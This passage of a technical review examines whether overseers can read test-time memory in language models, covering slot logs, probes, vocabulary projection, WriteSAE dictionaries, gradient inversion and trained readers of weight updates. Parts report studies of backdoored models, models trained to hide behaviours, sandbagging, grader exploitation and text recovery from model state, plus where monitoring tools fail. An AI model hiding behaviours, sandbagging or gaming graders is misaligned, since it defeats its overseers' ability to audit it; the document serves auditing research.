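Zhao and Jones ran a model on the Wikipedia article about Sakana AI to see when the gate opens. The gate stayed high for almost every token in the lower memory layer, but in the upper layer it rose on unfamiliar names, such as "Llion Jones" and "Ren Ito". An overseer could use the upper gate to choose which writes to examine first. However, the published examples cover only this article and the paper's own introduction, and an instruction in ordinary words might not raise the gate as a rare name does.

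In models with full attention, the gates settled near zero and the memory barely improved predictions. To correct this, Zhao and Jones restricted attention to the latest 512 tokens with 90% probability during training, and the gates then opened more often. Hybrids such as Qwen3.5 keep some full attention, so adding slots to one without changing its training could produce a memory that is easy to trace but has little effect on behaviour.

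In models that use the slots, the memory as a whole affects their predictions. Freezing it during testing made predictions significantly worse on long texts but had less effect on short web pages.

### Tracing a number back to the text

The tracing study used one of the 4,000-token texts, which the model read four times. The correct answer was 777143. For each digit, Zhao and Jones list the 16 slots that the model read, eight in each of two memory layers. Beside each slot, they print the token that last wrote to it, the next token (which the slot stored), and the surrounding words. A person can read this list without decoding any vectors.

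Zhao and Jones report that most of the slots held the right token. But in the printed example, the right token appears in 5 of the 16 slots for the first digit, 3 for the second, 13 for the third and 10 for the fourth, or about half overall. Many of the wrong slots for the first digit came from another identifier's number. Zhao and Jones attribute such errors to imperfect matching of the preceding text, not to failed storage. The model still combined the slots into the correct number.

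The text comes from two logs, not from the slot vectors. A small write log records eight slot numbers per token, which takes 32 bytes per token in each memory, or about 13 megabytes for three memories and 128,000 tokens. The token log then supplies the words.

### What the labels leave out

The tracing study supports only the claim that the source labels can point to the right passage in a short text. This is narrower than Zhao and Jones's claim that the design's "inherent interpretability" is a key advantage over black-box models.

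Each label shows only the latest write to its slot, which may also hold earlier ones. Zhao and Jones say they left out earlier writes to save space. For the second digit, the list marks seven of the 16 slots as empty, which seems to mean only that the latest update did not use them. They may still have held something.

Blending is also common. In 32,000 tokens of LAMBADA, 83% of slot accesses went to slots that the model used more than once. Processing 128,000 tokens takes about a million accesses, so each slot would receive about four even if the model spread them evenly. The tracing study was an easier case, because its 4,000 tokens took only about 33,000 accesses, which could all have gone to different slots.

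Even a slot written only once may not contain the value its label suggests. The loss trains the weighted average of eight slots, so one slot may hold a correction for what the other seven return. The published list also omits the weights, so it doesn't show which slots dominated the read and which barely contributed. Zhao and Jones did not change a slot's contents to see whether the digit changed, which would test fidelity directly.

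Better records would solve some of these problems. Under the update formula, a slot's vector is exactly its starting vector plus one term for each write. A log that also kept each write's coefficient, g_t w_(t,i) / n_i, could list every contributor instead of only the latest. The log would also need to record the document or user behind each write, because Zhao and Jones's models share one memory across all the sequences in a training batch. Determining what a blended vector represents in the model would still require another method.

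### Larger memories and useful collisions

In *Sparse Delta Memory*, Cabannes, Mazaré and colleagues at Meta (2026) tested a related design with 8 billion active parameters. It applies the gated delta rule to slots. In each head, a token writes to 64 slots and reads from a separately chosen set of 64, which may overlap with the first. The forgetting gate acts only on the slots being written, so a slot's content stays intact until another token writes to it.

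Their measurements show that sharing a slot can be useful. On ordinary text, the sets of slots that two tokens wrote to overlapped by 24% on average, whereas random choices would hardly overlap. The overlap was only 3% in some heads, while others reused about 1,200 slots and refreshed them in place. When a text changed the same fact several times, the new writes landed on the old slots far more often than chance, and the model gave the latest value in 47 of 48 trials. A label showing only the latest write would describe a slot well in such cases.

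Sharing a slot does harm when the model needs both items. With 200 pairs to remember, the model retrieved the right value 30% of the time when the keys were distinct letters and 3% when they were long random identifiers. Full attention scored 95% and 99% on the same two tests. An overseer therefore can't tell from a shared slot alone whether a new fact replaced an old one or the two became mixed.

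The larger design is also harder to trace, because each write touches 64 slots per head instead of eight and the table starts with content learned in training. In a 1.4-billion-parameter version, writes reached about 42% of the slots by the end of training while reads reached all of them, so some of what the model reads has no source in the current text. Starting from an empty table would avoid this, but it lowered that model's score on RULER, a set of long-text tests, from 31.4 to 28.0, still well above the 20.1 of a dense gated-delta model.

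*Fast Weights Recurrent Transformer* (2026) groups *Raven* (2026) with these two designs. Raven's write rule seems to make slots easier to label. Each write keeps a share of the selected slot's old content and replaces the rest with the new value. The slot therefore holds a weighted average of the values written to it, plus what remains of its starting vector, with no correction for other slots.

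### Speed and quality compared with dense memory

Zhao and Jones measured 42.8 samples per second for a model without the memory and 16.1 for one with slot memories at three of its layers, although the two did nearly the same amount of arithmetic. They blame the slowdown on scattered updates lacking the optimised code that attention and delta-rule layers already have.

The results from Meta suggest that they are right. Cabannes and colleagues wrote specialised code and compared models of 8 billion active parameters with matched arithmetic:

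| | Dense gated delta | Slots | Full attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per training step | 2.18 s | 2.52 s | 2.00 s |
| Average accuracy on short tasks | 55.7% | 56.8% | 56.7% |
| RULER, 4,000 to 131,000 tokens | 34.3% | 50.3% | 61.3% |

Training was 16% slower with slots than with the dense memory, but the difference in speed was only 3% when generating text after 131,000 tokens. The slot model's memory is several thousand times larger, so full snapshots take up much more storage.

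Zhao and Jones's quality comparison is less precise. They trained models with a dense fast-weight network in place of the slots, but they present the results in bar charts without stating the values. The dense network also has far fewer fast weights per layer, about 3.5 million compared with the slot table's 134 million. The Meta comparison is stronger evidence that slots can improve recall without extra arithmetic, though it does not test whether anyone can read the slots.

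### Confining lasting updates to chosen slots

Slots can also limit where ordinary finetuning stores new knowledge. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) used a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a table of one million slots, following the architecture in *Memory Layers at Scale* (2024). These slots are slow weights that change only when a developer trains them, so the results apply to test-time memory only by analogy.

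One batch of text can use up to about 100,000 slots, many of which serve general purposes such as grammar. The method updates only those that the new text uses unusually often. It scores each slot with a formula that search engines use to find distinctive words:

`score = (slot's share of accesses in the batch) × log(1001 / (1 + background batches that used it))`

The background consists of 1,000 batches of general text. A slot that appears in all of them scores zero, however often the new batch uses it.

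Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts in sequence, updating 500 slots at each step. They then measured how far its score fell on a separate set of questions. The score fell 89% after full finetuning and 71% with LoRA, which trains small low-rank matrices added to the model. It fell 11% when they updated only the chosen slots, and the model learned the new facts at least as well as with the other two methods.

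An overseer benefits because each update comes with a short list of the slots it changed. A developer could save the old vectors and restore them later, as long as no later update had reused the same slots. However, the list does not show what the slots contain, and a single fact involves many of them. Lin and colleagues looked for slots that the model used both in a question and in every paraphrase of its answer, and typically found 100 to 500. They found 169 for the name of the cat in the sitcom *Rising Damp*, although training 25 slots was enough for the model to answer correctly.

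In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) added memory slots to an existing model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, and logged which slots each batch used. They had to discard three of the model's original feed-forward layers and retrain the replacements before it worked properly again. They also tried choosing slots with a different score, based on how surprising a slot's use was compared with background use. This score protected older knowledge better when the model learned from one set of questions but slightly worse when it learned from another, so the best way to choose slots may depend on the material.

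## Analysing the memory matrix from outside

Slots and write logs have to be in place before the model runs. An overseer with only an ordinary model and a copy of its memory state has to analyse the matrix as it is. This doesn't slow or weaken the model, because it leaves the model unchanged, but it requires information that the matrix lacks.

### One matrix, endless sets of writes

Without fading, a memory state is a sum of products, one per write, each pairing a key with the value or correction that the memory added. If the keys are the columns of a matrix K and the added values are the rows of V, then S = KV. For any invertible matrix R of the right size,

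`S = K V = (K R)(R^-1 V)`

The columns of KR and the rows of R⁻¹V are therefore another set of keys and values that produces exactly the same state. There are infinitely many such matrices R.

Singular value decomposition is the usual way to choose one set. It splits a matrix into products, ordered from largest to smallest, whose keys are at right angles to one another and whose values are too. The table shows the result for the two writes worked by hand earlier.

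| | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|
| First write | (1, 0) | (3, 1) |
| Second write | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 5) |
| First product of the decomposition | (0.75, 0.66) | (0.48, 5.06) |
| Second product of the decomposition | (0.66, −0.75) | (2.35, −0.22) |

The two products add up to the matrix exactly, and the first alone accounts for 82% of its squared size, but neither is a pair the model wrote. An inspector needs further evidence to choose one set of pairs over another. That evidence can come from labelled examples, the model's slow weights or patterns that recur across many states.

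### Probes and swapped histories

A probe is trained on labelled examples. To test whether the memory records a user's age, a researcher could run the model on many conversations with users of known age, save the memory state after each one, and train a small classifier to predict age from the saved states. If the classifier also predicts age accurately in new conversations, the state contains information about age.

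*Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that one observation of a model's recurrent state (its memory state) can reveal a secret the user supplied, the conditions attached to that secret, the application's rules for responding, and personal attributes such as age.

A probe detects only what somebody thought to look for, so it won't find an unexpected instruction. It can also detect information that the model never uses. Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem with real test-time memory in robots in *TTT in VLA Models*. They added fast-weight networks to two models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. Each model processed a video of a person indicating one of three cups, stored the video in memory, and then had to pick up the same cup.

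Both models chose correctly less than a third of the time, worse than chance. With shorter videos, one of them scored 25% after 10,000 training steps and 13% after 60,000. Skipping the memory writes from the video barely changed the errors in the robot's movements, and the robots tended to reach for the same positions with or without a demonstration.

The memory might never have stored the target, later writes might have erased it, or the rest of the model might not have used it. A successful probe would rule out the first two explanations but not the third. Zhou and colleagues therefore propose measuring separately whether a probe can decode the target and whether the memory affects the robot's decisions. For the first, they suggest reading every memory with the same fixed query to reduce the current camera image's influence on the result.

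For the second, they propose swapping in memory from a different history. The image, the robot's position, the instruction and the random noise stay the same, while the memory comes from the correct demonstration, a different one, or the starting weights. If the robot's choice changes with the memory, the memory affects the decision. The histories should match in posture, layout and stage of the task, because otherwise the robot might respond to one of those differences instead. They also suggest comparing a memory that is read-only after the demonstration with one that keeps updating, to see whether later writes erase the target.

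Zhou and colleagues report no results from either of these proposed tests. They did use a related swap during training, adding a penalty whenever the wrong demonstration gave a smaller error than the right one, but saw no clear improvement. The penalty may have been a weak training signal, because it is zero when a model ignores its memory and so makes the same error with both demonstrations.

In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) experimented on the test-time memory of a language model, Qwen3.5-9B. Each prompt contained a dictionary of eight entries, such as "mango=wood", followed by a question about one of them. For two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions, they copied the output of one group of three gated-delta layers at the final token from the first prompt into the second. The model then answered the first prompt's question in 99 of 100 prompt pairs.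 Copying the output of any other group never had this effect. Copying the group's memory state instead of its output also redirected the answer.

In this experiment, the state carried the word the question was about but not its dictionary entry. The next attention layer used that word to look up the answer in its own cache. An overseer whose probe found "mango" in the memory could easily mistake this pointer for the fact about mango. In hybrid models, finding a word in the memory does not show what the model uses it for.

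Zeng and colleagues also show why deleting part of a memory can be a misleading test. Removing the same group's output cut the next attention layer's weight on the correct entry from 0.83 to 0.06, but accuracy stayed at 100% because later attention layers compensated. Measuring only accuracy would have suggested that the removed layers didn't matter.

### Projecting the state onto the vocabulary

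The model's slow weights determine how words become queries and how reads become words. Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, used these weights to translate a whole memory state into a table of words. Mamba is a family of models whose memory is also a fixed-size matrix. Their simplified version has one layer, no gates and a memory that only adds new pairs. They trained it to recall associations. After the sequence "A 6 B 3 C 7", for example, the model receives B and should output 3.

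Let Q be a matrix whose columns are the queries that the model would compute for each word in its vocabulary, and let O be the matrix that turns a read into a score for each word. The translated table is

`T = O S^T Q`

The entry in row 3 and column B is the score that "3" would get as the answer if the next token were "B". The method does not try to find the original keys and values, so it doesn't matter that many sets of them could produce S. It also probes with the model's queries, which avoids the mismatch that can mislead an inspector who probes with keys.

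Koren and colleagues faced a similar ambiguity in the slow weights. Rotating one weight matrix and reversing the rotation in the next leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, so the code may not be visible in any single matrix. They therefore multiplied all the matrices on each side of the state, which cancels such rotations.

The raw state looked like noise, but the translated table closely resembled the true table of associations in the text. This result appeared in trained models of several sizes, although the evidence is pictures rather than a measured share of recovered pairs.

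In such a simple model, the table's fidelity is guaranteed, because column B is exactly the output that the model gives for B. Its accuracy is therefore the same as the model's recall, for which Koren and colleagues derive an approximate formula:

`p = Φ( sqrt(N D / (F + N)) - sqrt(2 ln V) )`

Here p is the probability that the right answer has the highest score, F is the number of stored pairs, V is the vocabulary size, N and D are the dimensions of the keys and values, and Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function. For a 128 by 128 state and a vocabulary of 50,000, the formula gives a probability of 95% with about 285 stored pairs and 50% with about 630. Every column has a highest score, even the columns of words that never appeared in the text, so an inspector also needs a way to tell stored pairs from noise.

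Large language models don't meet these conditions. A word's query depends on the words around it and on all the layers below, so there is no single column for "B". Later layers transform each read before it reaches the output. Natural text also rarely consists of pairs of single tokens. Koren and colleagues tested ordinary Mamba-2 models of up to 2.7 billion parameters, but only measured their recall, which fell as the number of facts grew. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) adds that standard language-model training does not reliably develop the recall that such memories can learn when trained on the task directly. An ordinary model's state may therefore not contain a clean table.

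The projection needs no training. However, with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the full table has 22.5 billion entries per head, so an inspector would have to compute columns only for selected words or keep only the highest scores.

### WriteSAE: a dictionary of writes

Young's WriteSAE is a sparse autoencoder for finding patterns that recur across many states. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses its input as a sum of a few atoms from a learned dictionary. Young gives each atom the shape of a gated-delta write. Atom i is the product w_i c_iᵀ, where w_i acts as a key and c_i as a value, so an atom for a 128-by-128 state takes only 256 numbers. An ordinary sparse autoencoder could treat the same state as a list of 16,384 numbers, but each of its atoms would then be equally long and might mix several writes.

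For the training data, Young ran Qwen3.5-0.8B on 5,000 web passages of 1,024 tokens and saved about five million states per head. The autoencoder subtracts the average state M, gives each of its 2,048 atoms a coefficient, and keeps the 32 largest. Training minimises

`|| S - M - sum over i of z_i w_i c_i^T ||² + (small term that revives unused atoms)`

where z_i is the coefficient of atom i. The main term measures only how well the atoms rebuild the whole state. The training loss does not compare the atoms with the writes that produced it.

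Young's main example is head 4 in layer 9. Of its 2,048 atoms, 316 were still in use on held-out text. The directions of 222 of these resembled the model's own writes at the positions where each atom was active, with a typical cosine similarity of 0.26 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). The other 94 showed almost no resemblance.

A person labels an atom by looking at the passages in which it is active. One atom was active at punctuation next to numerals in lists, another on pieces of newly introduced names, and a third on continuations of factual statements. Such labels are readable but identify only a type of content, so an overseer can learn from them that the memory has just stored part of a name, but not whose name it is.

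### Replacing a real write with an atom

Young tested whether the atoms could substitute for the model's real writes. At a position where the autoencoder is active, the test replaces one head's write with the atom that has the largest coefficient, scaled by that coefficient, and lets the model continue. One comparison run deletes the write, and another replaces it with a random atom scaled by the same coefficient. Young measured the effect of each change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's normal next-token probabilities and its probabilities after the change, which is zero if the two are identical.

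In Qwen3.5-0.8B, the atom caused less change than deletion at 92.4% of 4,851 positions from one head in each of three layers. The average over 87 atoms in the main head was 89.8%, and heads across layer 9 ranged from 82.6% to 93.2%. In Mamba-2-370M, with atoms adapted to its different write rule, the atom caused less change than deletion at 88.1% of 2,500 positions. The table gives the median divergence in each case.

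| | Atom | Write deleted | Random atom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 1 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 9 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 17 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 |
| Mamba-2-370M, layer 24 | 0.97 | 1.62 | 2.32 |

This is direct evidence from real test-time memory that the atoms capture something the model uses. But doing better than deletion is a low standard, and the atoms are only rough substitutes for the writes. In layers 1 and 17, the median divergence with the atom was still over 70% of the median with no write. In the main head, deleting a write typically changed the model's most probable next token at 63 to 70% of positions, and inserting the atom instead still changed it at 40 to 42%.

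These large effects are also hard to reconcile with another of Young's measurements. In 20 passages, deleting every write at which the 222 write-like atoms were active raised the prediction error by only 0.005 bits per token.

The results also do not show that an atom needs the shape or direction of a write. Atoms that hardly resembled the model's writes beat deletion 89.0% of the time, compared with 91.4% for atoms that did, a difference that could be due to chance. Young also trained an ordinary autoencoder on flattened states and took the largest product from the singular value decomposition of its output. In the main Qwen head, this simpler method scored 91.36% and WriteSAE scored 91.25%. In a separate comparison on Mamba-2, WriteSAE scored higher, at 82.9% to 76.3%.

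### Predicting the change in a token's score

Young's formula for predicting a change in a token's score, already described in words, can be written out for an atom. Suppose we add a small multiple e of the atom w cᵀ to the state. If we ignore erasure by later keys, only the gates shrink this addition. Let G be the product of those gates. A read with query q then changes by e G (w · q) c. If this change passes more or less directly to the output, then

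`change in score = e × G × (w · q) × (c · u)`

where u is the token's output vector, mapped into the head's value dimensions. The last factor is a vocabulary projection of a single atom, so the formula tests part of the previous method in a model trained on ordinary text.

The formula's 98% fit for eight atoms is a median R² of 0.98, and a larger check with 50 atoms gave the same figure. Young's main text describes the formula as having no fitted parameters. But in the appendix's derivation, G also absorbs the effects of later layers and is fitted by least squares, separately for each combination of prompt, atom and token. This fitting makes the 0.98 much weaker evidence that an overseer could predict an effect in advance. The fit also holds only for the most probable tokens, and R² was about 0.05 for the token ranked 50th.

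A stricter test used the output weights to choose a direction that should raise a given token's score, and wrote it into the memory at one position. The score rose in 84.6% of 2,000 trials, but the correlation between the predicted and measured size of the change was only 0.16.

Stronger edits visibly changed the text. Young chose tokens that the model initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th and wrote their directions at three consecutive positions, at three times the size of a normal write. The chosen token then appeared in all 300 continuations, up from a third without the edit. Tokens initially ranked 17,000th or lower never appeared. This confirms that changing the memory can steer behaviour. But the directions came from the output weights, not the dictionary, so the result does not show that the dictionary's atoms describe what the model stored.

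### Where the dictionary fails

The most serious failure is in Qwen3.5-4B, where atoms beat deletion at only 48% of 600 positions, about chance, in the one head that Young tested. Poor training doesn't seem to explain this, because the autoencoder rebuilt that head's states with a quarter of the error of the main head in the smaller model (5.6 × 10⁻⁶ compared with 2.2 × 10⁻⁵). Results within the smaller model also suggest that reconstruction error is a poor guide to whether atoms beat deletion. In layer 9, the heads with the highest and lowest errors differed by a factor of about 40, but atoms beat deletion about 90% of the time in both.

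The decomposition at the start of this section shows how this can happen, because its two products rebuild the state perfectly but neither matches a write. A state is what remains of many writes after fading, erasing and overlap. If the loss measures only how well the atoms rebuild the state, it can be low for any set of atoms that adds up to that state. The latest write may also be such a small part of the state that missing it barely raises the error.

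DeltaNet, a model that uses the delta rule without a forgetting gate, is an extreme example. In the head that Young tested, a single product made up almost 98% of the state's squared size. The atoms that resembled writes matched them almost perfectly, with a cosine similarity of 0.997, but atoms beat deletion only 48.3% of the time. Young attributes this to the memory never fading, which makes the atom learn the average direction of the whole history instead of the effect of the current write. In RWKV-7, a third type of model, atoms beat deletion 45.3% of the time.

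Young suggests training the dictionary to match the direction of writes as well as the state. An overseer who can run the model can record its real writes to train on, but those records would already allow exact attribution.

The score formula failed at the 4B site, as it had on Mamba-2. R² was slightly below zero in both cases, so predicting the average change every time would have worked better. Young's text edits had no effect on Mamba-2 in 3,600 trials. In another layer of the 4B model, strengthening atoms linked to sentence boundaries reduced line breaks from 16.8 to 11.2 per 400 tokens. A similar edit for proper nouns had no effect at the site where replacement had failed.

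Dictionaries also differ from one training run to the next. When Young retrained with a different random seed, the numbers of write-like and other atoms stayed similar, but under 1% of individual atoms reappeared with a cosine similarity above 0.9. Two auditors who each trained a dictionary would therefore have to label their atoms separately and could not check each other's findings atom by atom. A label such as "newly introduced name" may describe one useful way of dividing up the state rather than a unit the model uses.

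The replacement test also changes only one write in one head at a time. A fact or instruction may depend on many writes in many heads, and the test doesn't show whether a set of atoms captures their combined effect. When Young substituted atoms across all 16 heads of layer 9, perplexity rose by only 0.76%. That is encouraging for ordinary text, but perplexity is averaged over many tokens, so it can barely change even when a single rare item is lost.

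The method does not change the model, but every head in every layer of every model needs its own dictionary. Young puts one training configuration at about six hours on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor. At that rate, the 2,304 memory heads of Qwen3.5-27B would take nearly 14,000 hours. If every atom had a full 16,384-number detector, the dictionaries would contain about 79 billion numbers, almost three times as many as the model itself. A compact version, which detects each atom with another product of two vectors, would need about 2.5 billion but rebuilds the states less accurately.

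### Recovering text from a weight update

Federated learning researchers have studied how to recover text from gradients, which also drive writes to test-time memory. In federated learning, many devices train a shared model by sending gradients or weight updates instead of their private data. This does not protect privacy if someone can recover the data from what the devices send.

*From Efficiency to Leakage* (2026) describes the simplest case, a linear layer that computes Wx + b from an input x. For a single example, the gradient for each row of W is x multiplied by some number, and the gradient for the matching entry of b is that same number. Dividing the row's gradient by the gradient for that entry of b gives x exactly.

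Similar arithmetic applies to a single delta-rule write. Without fading, the write changes the state by one product of a key and a correction. In the worked example, subtracting the first state from the second leaves rows (−1.08, 2.64) and (−1.44, 3.52). Keys have length 1 and the rows are in the ratio 0.6 to 0.8, so the key must be (0.6, 0.8) or its opposite. Dividing the first row by 0.6 gives the correction, (−1.8, 4.4). Adding the (1.8, 0.6) that the memory previously returned for this key gives (0, 5), the value that the model wrote. This last step assumes that b is 1; otherwise, the inspector must also know b. If a gate shrinks the old state, the inspector must first find the value of a for which S' − aS is a single product. This is usually possible, because any other value leaves part of the old matrix behind.

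Two consecutive snapshots can reveal a write that one snapshot cannot. But an overseer who can copy the state after every token could instead record the keys and values directly, which would take much less space. The recovered write is also only a pair of vectors, and turning it into text means searching for tokens that would produce the same vectors through the slow weights.

The problem is much harder when an update combines many tokens, as it does in memories that write in chunks. Work on ordinary training gradients offers some methods for separating them. *SOMP* (2026) starts with the summed gradient of several texts. It uses parts of the gradient to find a small pool of likely tokens, builds candidate sentences from them with help from a language model, then selects the few sentences whose gradients best add up to the total. The last step resembles WriteSAE, except that each atom is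 the gradient of a real sentence, so it is already readable. The attack in *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025) alternates between adjusting continuous vectors to fit the gradient and choosing real tokens close to them. *TIGER* (2026) belongs to the same line of research.

Updates that accumulate over many steps are even harder to analyse. The attack in *From Efficiency to Leakage* deals with this by planting neurons that respond to only one example during all of training. An overseer examining a finished model doesn't have these neurons, and comparing two snapshots taken thousands of tokens apart is similarly difficult.

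All these methods target ordinary training, and there seems to be no published attempt to apply them to test-time memory. It is unclear how well they would work there. Recovering a token could be harder because a memory write fits a learned value that may omit much of the token, whereas an ordinary gradient comes from the error in predicting real text. But the same token writes to every memory head, so a correct guess would have to match thousands of matrices at once, which could make wrong guesses easier to rule out.

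The closest work on memory itself is *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025), which runs text through a frozen Mamba model and trains a second Mamba to reconstruct the text, token by token, from the final state alone. It then compares the reconstruction with the original by part of speech, named entity and type of text to see what the memory loses.

Text is easier to recover when each vector belongs to one token than from a memory state, which can't be decoded one position at a time. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes a method that works through a text position by position, adjusting a trial input until the model's internal vector matches the recorded one and then choosing the nearest token. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) reports recovering nearly 100% of a user's input from the attention cache when the attacker has prior knowledge of the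 model.

A decoder trained to reconstruct text can fill gaps with plausible guesses, because it is a language model. An overseer with the slow weights can check the reconstruction by running it through the original model and comparing the resulting state with the real one. A mismatch would show that the reconstruction is wrong. As with a token log, a match would be weaker evidence about early passages whose effect on the state the gates have reduced.

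## Trained readers that describe weight changes in words

The methods in the previous section produce vectors, word scores or guesses at the original text, which a person must then interpret. A trained reader is a language model, or an adapter for one, trained to describe in words what a weight update contains. Nearly all the evidence comes from ordinary finetuning, where the update is usually a LoRA adapter that stays fixed while the reader examines it.

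### The training recipe

Finetuned models rarely come with an accurate description of what they learned, so researchers make their own examples. They choose a topic or other content, generate text that teaches it, and finetune a copy of a base model on that text. The difference between the copy's weights and the base model's is a weight update whose content they know. They repeat this hundreds or thousands of times, then train one reader on all the updates.

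In each training step, they attach a frozen update to the reader, ask a question, and compare the reader's answer with the known content. The loss is

`L = - average over updates i of log p(y_i | q_i, base weights + update_i + reader)`

where q_i is the question and y_i is the correct description. Only the reader's own weights change. The reader never sees the text that produced an update, so it can learn about the content only through the update's effect on its computation. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, introduced this method as Diff Interpretation Tuning. Later work, including *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026), formulates the task in the same way.

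With the update attached, the reader doesn't have to interpret raw numbers, because the base model can already use the update. The alternative is to supply the numbers as input. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) finetuned a 3-billion-parameter model to read networks of about 2,000 parameters, with one token for each row of weights. They trained it to recognise harmless oddities, such as neurons that never activate, then tested it on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger switches on. The model caught 94% of the simplest backdoored networks but also flagged 20% of the clean ones. It detects unusual weights and can't describe what the backdoor does.

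### Recovering a hidden topic

Goel and colleagues made 4,760 updates, each of which trained a model to favor a different topic, such as the NBA or quantum mechanics. The model favored the topic only when a message began with a trigger containing three specific digits. They trained a reader on 4,660 of the updates and tested it on the other 100 by asking "What topic were you trained on?" A second model scored each answer's similarity to the true topic from 1 to 5.

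The reader averaged 4.76 on Qwen3-4B and 4.82 on Gemma3-4B. Without the reader, Qwen3-4B scored 1.21 on the same question. The score was 1.38 when another model guessed the topic from Qwen3-4B's replies to 20 ordinary questions, and 4.73 when the trigger was added to those questions. The reader therefore did as well as an auditor who already knew the trigger. It also scored 4.66 and 4.58 when the trigger was an invisible character, which it had not been trained on.

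Training the reader took many examples. A reader trained on 36 updates scored 2.32, one trained on 145 scored 3.78, and one trained on 1,165 scored 4.73. Training on four times as many updates made almost no further difference.

In a second task, each update came from 100 invented news stories based on one headline, and the reader had to state the headline. It averaged 4.22 on Qwen3-4B and 4.56 on Gemma3-4B. A reader trained on one task was nearly useless on the other. On Qwen3-4B, the topic reader scored 1.25 on headlines and the headline reader scored 1.22 on topics, little better than asking the model directly. Goel and colleagues attribute this to small and uniform training sets. The high scores show that a reader can learn to report one kind of content, but they don't show that it can read updates in general.

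How well a reader works also depends on the form of the update. The topic reader was trained only on rank-1 adapters, the most compact kind, but worked well on adapters up to rank 64. When finetuning changed all the weights, it still scored 4.58 on Gemma3-4B but only 2.75 on Qwen3-4B.

### Reporting behaviours that models hide

*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied the recipe to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 and a wider range of content. The researchers built 682 finetuned models covering eight types of behaviour, including backdoors, harmful and harmless roles, rare quirks, crude decision rules, and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

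Their main test was *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models that each have one of 14 concerning behaviours, such as subtly promoting Russia's interests, and have been further trained not to admit to it. An AI agent investigates each model with a given tool and succeeds if any of its ten guesses is right. The agent succeeded 59% of the time with a reader trained on six of the eight behaviour types, 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best tool that examines a model's internals.

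These figures measure the agent and the tool together. *AuditBench* warns that accurate evidence from a tool often fails to improve the agent's results, because the agent may underuse the tool or draw the wrong conclusion. The lead over the next-best tool is also modest, given the work of building hundreds of finetuned models.

In two further tests, the reader described only part of what the models had learned. In the first, nine models had learned to answer harmful requests written in a cipher. A program that summarised the reader's answers identified the loss of refusals 57.8% of the time, but the reader never mentioned the cipher. In the second, a model had 52 related habits that all exploited flaws in an automated grader. Over 100 questions, the reader reported 16 of them, compared with 2 when the reader was not used, but it never stated the goal behind them. The second test is closer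 to test-time memory, which also holds many items at once.

Larger models gave better results. On new behaviours of the types used in training, accuracy rose from 37.7% for a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 to 77.3% for the 14-billion version, while models without a reader stayed below 10% at every size. Training on more types of behaviour also helped, but mostly with familiar types. When Shenoy and colleagues increased the number of types from one to seven for the 14-billion model, accuracy on those types rose from 20.5% to 64.4%. On AuditBench, the reader's own accuracy rose from 1.9% with one type to 10.0% with five, then levelled off.

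Introspection Adapters may no longer lead on this benchmark, because *LoRAcles* reports state-of-the-art results on it with readers that take an adapter's weights as input. It makes its training updates from small sets of ordinary pretraining documents, so nobody has to invent behaviours. Performance improved smoothly as the number of updates grew to 100,000. *LoRAcles* also reports some success at stating backdoor triggers in words, but warns that the readers tend to make things up and that they report only the most prominent changes.

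Whether a method can find content in the weights depends partly on how the content got there. *SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing* reports strong results on AuditBench models trained on documents that describe a behaviour, but results near the baseline on models trained on conversations that demonstrate it. Test-time memory writes content to the weights in yet another way, so success on finetuned models is only weak evidence that a method will work on test-time memory.

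### Invented reports

A reader learns what correct descriptions usually look like as well as how to interpret updates, so it can plausibly describe something that isn't in the update. Shenoy and colleagues added a second training stage to reduce this. They set aside 10% of the models, had the reader describe them, and scored each description from 1 to 10. They then trained the reader to prefer descriptions that scored at least 7 over others that scored at least two points lower. This improved accuracy, particularly on AuditBench.

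The reader still tended to report behaviours from its training set when it was tested on models that had none of them. In the sandbagging test, 33.0% of its answers about two sandbagging models claimed some kind of sandbagging, but so did 15.8% of its answers about AuditBench models that don't sandbag. If these rates held generally, one such claim would only about double the odds that a model was sandbagging. The claims also copied the form of the training examples. A typical claim was that the model would answer questions about current events incorrectly unless it received a password, which these models did not do.

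The mix of training examples also affects what a reader fails to report. When Shenoy and colleagues added harmless roles to the training set, the reader's rate of reporting one group of AuditBench behaviours fell from 40.5% to 25.6%. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes a similar fault in readers of activations, the internal numbers a model computes while processing text. These readers can miss particular concepts that are present in the activations. An overseer therefore can't treat a reader's failure to report something as evidence that it is absent.

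In *Imprint Reader*, Chen, Lin and Shao (2026) trained a reader to answer that an update contained no new knowledge or behaviour when it was empty or made of random numbers. These updates appeared in a quarter of the training examples. The loss on these examples fell quickly, but this is weak evidence that the training worked, because the reader only had to learn a few standard replies. Chen and colleagues don't report how often the finished reader describes content in an empty or random update. Random numbers may also be easy to tell apart from a real update, so a harder test would use real updates that lack the content in question.

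### Exact facts without hints

Chen and colleagues also tried to remove clues from the questions. They chose each question independently of the update, from a pool of 224 general ones such as "summarize the knowledge change you just experienced". The mutual information between question and content is therefore zero, so the reader cannot use the question to infer which fact or behaviour the update contains.

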